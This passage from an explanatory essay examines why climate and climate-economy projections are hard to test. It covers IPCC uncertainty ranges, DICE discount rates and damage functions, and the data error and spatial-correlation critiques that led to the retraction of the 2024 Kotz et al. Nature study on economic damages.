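The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had to decide how far to trust such models in its 2013 report. For very high emissions, the models' 90% range for warming by the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8°C above the average for 1986–2005. (The team designing the next set of scenarios now considers emissions that high implausible, according to Somaiya and Holden (2026), in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog.)

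The panel called that range "likely", which in IPCC reports means at least a 66% chance of being right, instead of giving it a 90% chance. Thompson and Smith read this as about a two-thirds chance. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a range with a 66% chance has to be 1.7 times as wide to reach 90%, which here gives about 1.8 to 5.6°C.

Thompson and Smith praise the panel for giving decision-makers a forecast together with its limits. They also point out that the scientists who made this judgement had worked on the models themselves. After spending thousands of hours refining the models' range, those scientists decided that the models left out more uncertainty than the refinements could remove. But the 66% didn't come from a repeatable calculation, and nobody can compare it with the outcome until the end of the century.

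By the 2021 report, the raw range had become harder to defend. In the newest models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the planet by 1.8 to 5.6°C, and some of the most sensitive models had simulated too much warming in recent decades. For the first time, the panel combined the models' projections of global temperature with observed warming, which gave less weight to models that had warmed too fast. It also used a separate estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, based on physics, temperature records and past climates, with a 90% range of 2 to 5°C.

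The same report reprinted many of the old projections in a figure called *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*. The recent temperatures that confirmed the old projections were also used in producing the new ones, so testing the new ones will require other observations.

### Discounting the year 2126

The economist William Nordhaus, whose 1977 projection is one of the 17, later built the best-known climate-economy model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). In DICE, the economy produces goods and emissions, the emissions warm the planet, and the warming destroys a share of what the economy produces. The program searches for the path of emission cuts that makes people best off over several centuries. That path depends heavily on two inputs, the discount rate and the damage function.

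The discount rate converts future losses into today's money:

value today = future damage / (1 + rate)^years

Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $249 today at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about $12 at 4.5%. A government using the lower rate would therefore be willing to spend about 20 times as much to prevent the same damage.

Economists usually build the rate from three numbers:

rate = impatience + (weight on inequality × growth in income)

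The second part reflects the idea that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, used 0.1% + (1 × 1.3%) = 1.4%. A rate of 4.5%, in the range Nordhaus has used, could come from 1.5% + (2 × 1.5%).

Growth is a forecast that people in 2126 will be able to check. But impatience here means giving people's welfare less weight because they live later, and no measurement can show how much less weight a government should give it. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. Those returns are relevant because they show how people treat their own money, but not everyone accepts that they settle what we owe to people who have not been born.

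### The shape of the damage

The damage function gives the share of world output that is lost at each level of warming. A typical curve from Nordhaus's work is

share lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

where T is the warming in °C since before industrialisation. In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman added a term, (T/6.081)^6.754, inside the outer brackets. He chose the numbers so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of all output.

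| Warming | Nordhaus-type curve | Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far, and at that level the two curves differ by 0.005% of output, a difference no economist could measure. The economist with ten years of house prices had the same difficulty. With Weitzman's curve and the 1.4% rate, the loss from 6°C of warming in 100 years is worth about 130 times as much today as with the other curve and the 4.5% rate.

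In 2013, Robert Pindyck of MIT called climate-economy models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis." He argued that their damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to cut emissions.

Modellers replied that the curves have a basis in data. In 2017, Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat surveyed the published estimates of damage. Nordhaus fits his curve to such estimates and adds a quarter for effects the studies leave out. Other defenders, such as John Weyant, said the models are most useful for showing how the parts of the problem interact. Governments also need some figure for the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, because leaving that harm out of a cost-benefit calculation treats it as zero.

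These replies answer the charge that the curves are invented, but only for small amounts of warming. At 6°C, the curve extends far beyond any data, and the added quarter is itself a judgement. Needing a figure is also not evidence that a particular figure is right.

Some of the underlying data are also doubtful. One common method compares warm and cool places today and treats the difference in their incomes as the effect of warming. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) argues that trade reduces these differences. American farming, for instance, depends on soil that formed in past climates and on a national market that took centuries to develop. If the whole world warms, a hot region can't count on buying food from regions unaffected by warming.

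Newer studies compare hotter and cooler years in the same place, so they have to assume how long the harm lasts. Suppose each hot year lowers output by 1%. If the economy recovers fully each time, output after 50 hot years is 1% below normal. If it never makes up the lost growth, output is almost 40% below normal (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). Somaiya and Holden write that there is still "no consensus on the basic relationship" between climate change and economic damage. They put a full range of climate projections through one damage function and got losses between 0% and 7% of GDP. They also found that the choice of damage function adds more uncertainty than the climate does.

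### One country in the data

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a prominent study of this newer kind in *Nature*. They used income data from regions within countries and allowed for a change in climate to slow growth for up to ten years. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without climate change. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a website that tracks withdrawn papers, the loss came to $38 trillion a year.

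The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate change. It adopted the new damage function that November (NGFS, 2024). Estimated losses in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% of world GDP in the scenario with the fastest emission cuts, and from 5% to 15% under current policies. The network warned users that the range of uncertainty was wide.

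World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* defended the choice, arguing that risk assessments should be cautious and that low damage estimates would probably understate the danger. Caution is a good reason to test banks against a severe scenario, but it doesn't make that scenario more likely. A supervisor can run the test by simply assuming a 15% loss.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. For one of them, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang removed one country at a time from the data, as the Daily Herald describes. The results hardly changed until they removed Uzbekistan. The projected loss then fell from 19% to 6% in 2050, and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

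In the study's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures, cited in Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts*, put the country's annual growth between −0.2% and 7.7% over 40 years. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fall in 2000 to a currency conversion error for 1995–1999, which made the series jump where it met figures from another source. The usual way of fitting such a model minimises the sum of the squared errors, so missing one growth figure by 90 points counts as much as missing 900 figures by 3 points each.

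The other critique concerned the number of independent observations. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that the study had divided countries into about 20 regions on average and treated the regions as largely independent. But the part of growth that the model didn't explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. When observations are correlated, they contain less information about an average:

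equivalent independent observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent regions. The original study did not allow for this correlation, and the bank's first program made the same kind of mistake about its loans. When Schötz allowed for it, the results were no longer statistically significant. The original study had found that damage under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in his version this did not happen before 2100.

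Kotz and his co-authors broadly agreed with the criticisms. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that joined two sources, added a control for slow trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. The central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They made these changes together, after seeing the critiques, so the 17% does not independently confirm the 19%.

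Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision did not solve the problem he had raised, because regions that share an economy are correlated whether or not they are close. He found a correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart, but only 0.17 between closer regions in different countries. PIK replied that the correlations faded with distance.

*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts responsibility for the mistakes but maintains that climate damage will be substantial and exceed the cost of cutting emissions. The retraction doesn't show that this claim is false.

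In a notice on its scenario page earlier in 2025, the NGFS had told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". After the paper was retracted, NGFS (2025) asked users to take the retraction into account and promised a new method in the scenarios due at the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

### Substitutes for a direct test

Expert judgement can allow for things that no model contains, as the IPCC's did. Smith has built a simpler form of this into some forecasting systems, which show a "purple light" when a model enters conditions for which there are no data, to warn people not to rely on its output as usual. Thompson and Smith consider experts the final arbiters until the outcome is known. But experts can't allow for a danger that none of them has thought of. Kahneman and Klein also say that people need feedback to develop reliable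 intuition, and nobody has had feedback on forecasts for 2100.

Pindyck's alternative to the models is to survey experts, and the result depends heavily on whose answers are counted. In 2019 he used such a survey to estimate the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. The average was $200 or more, but it fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed extreme answers and kept only the experts who felt confident.

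Agreement among models can reveal a fault in one that differs. If 29 models warm by about 3°C and one warms by 7°C, its builders should look for a mistake. Agreement can't reveal a fault they all share, though, and climate models have a lot in common. Reto Knutti and colleagues showed in 2013 that they form families, because modelling groups borrow code from each other and build on their own older models. The formula for Schötz's regions also applies to models. If the errors of 30 models have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of two independent models.

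The Kotz study's projected loss for 2100 was about three times as large as earlier estimates, but removing Uzbekistan's data brought it close to them. The original disagreement was a useful warning of a possible error, but the closer match is weaker evidence that the earlier estimates are right, because studies in this field rely on similar data and methods.

Testing a model against past conditions can expose a fault if those conditions trigger it, as the ice age did for CESM2. For models of economic damage, the results of such tests have been discouraging so far. In *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2025) tested how well 708 climate variables predicted economic growth in 203 countries, using data left out of the fitting. Average temperature, the usual choice, did not help to predict growth. The most reliable predictor, a measure of the previous year's highest humidity,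 did not help much.

Warming could harm growth even if past data don't clearly show it. A country's growth rate changes by several percentage points from year to year for other reasons, so a loss of 1% in hot years would be hard to detect, though it could add up to almost 40% over 50 years. Tests on past growth also can't distinguish two damage curves that separate only above 3°C.

The past data also need checking before use. Schötz and colleagues found that an earlier version of the regional dataset showed Madrid's output per person falling by almost 90% in 1995, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. World Bank data showed Oman's growing a millionfold in 1965. Removing such errors does not always weaken the case for climate damage. In one of their examples, the effect of temperature became statistically significant only after they cleaned the data.

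Automatic checks for unusual values existed well before the Kotz study. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* (2018), Felix Pretis and colleagues used one that flagged 81 observations, compared with about seven expected by chance.

Open code and data let people outside the research team run such checks. Schötz used the files that Kotz and his co-authors had made public, and removing one country at a time is simple once the data are available. Peer reviewers had missed the error, and central banks had been using the result for nine months when the critiques appeared. Hsiang said afterwards that everyone who works with data has "some responsibility to look at the data".

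But publishing the files didn't settle what the damage will be. Both sides could see that Uzbekistan's figures were wrong but still disagreed about how to treat correlated regions. The files also contain no data on how an economy copes with 4°C of warming, because no modern economy has experienced it.
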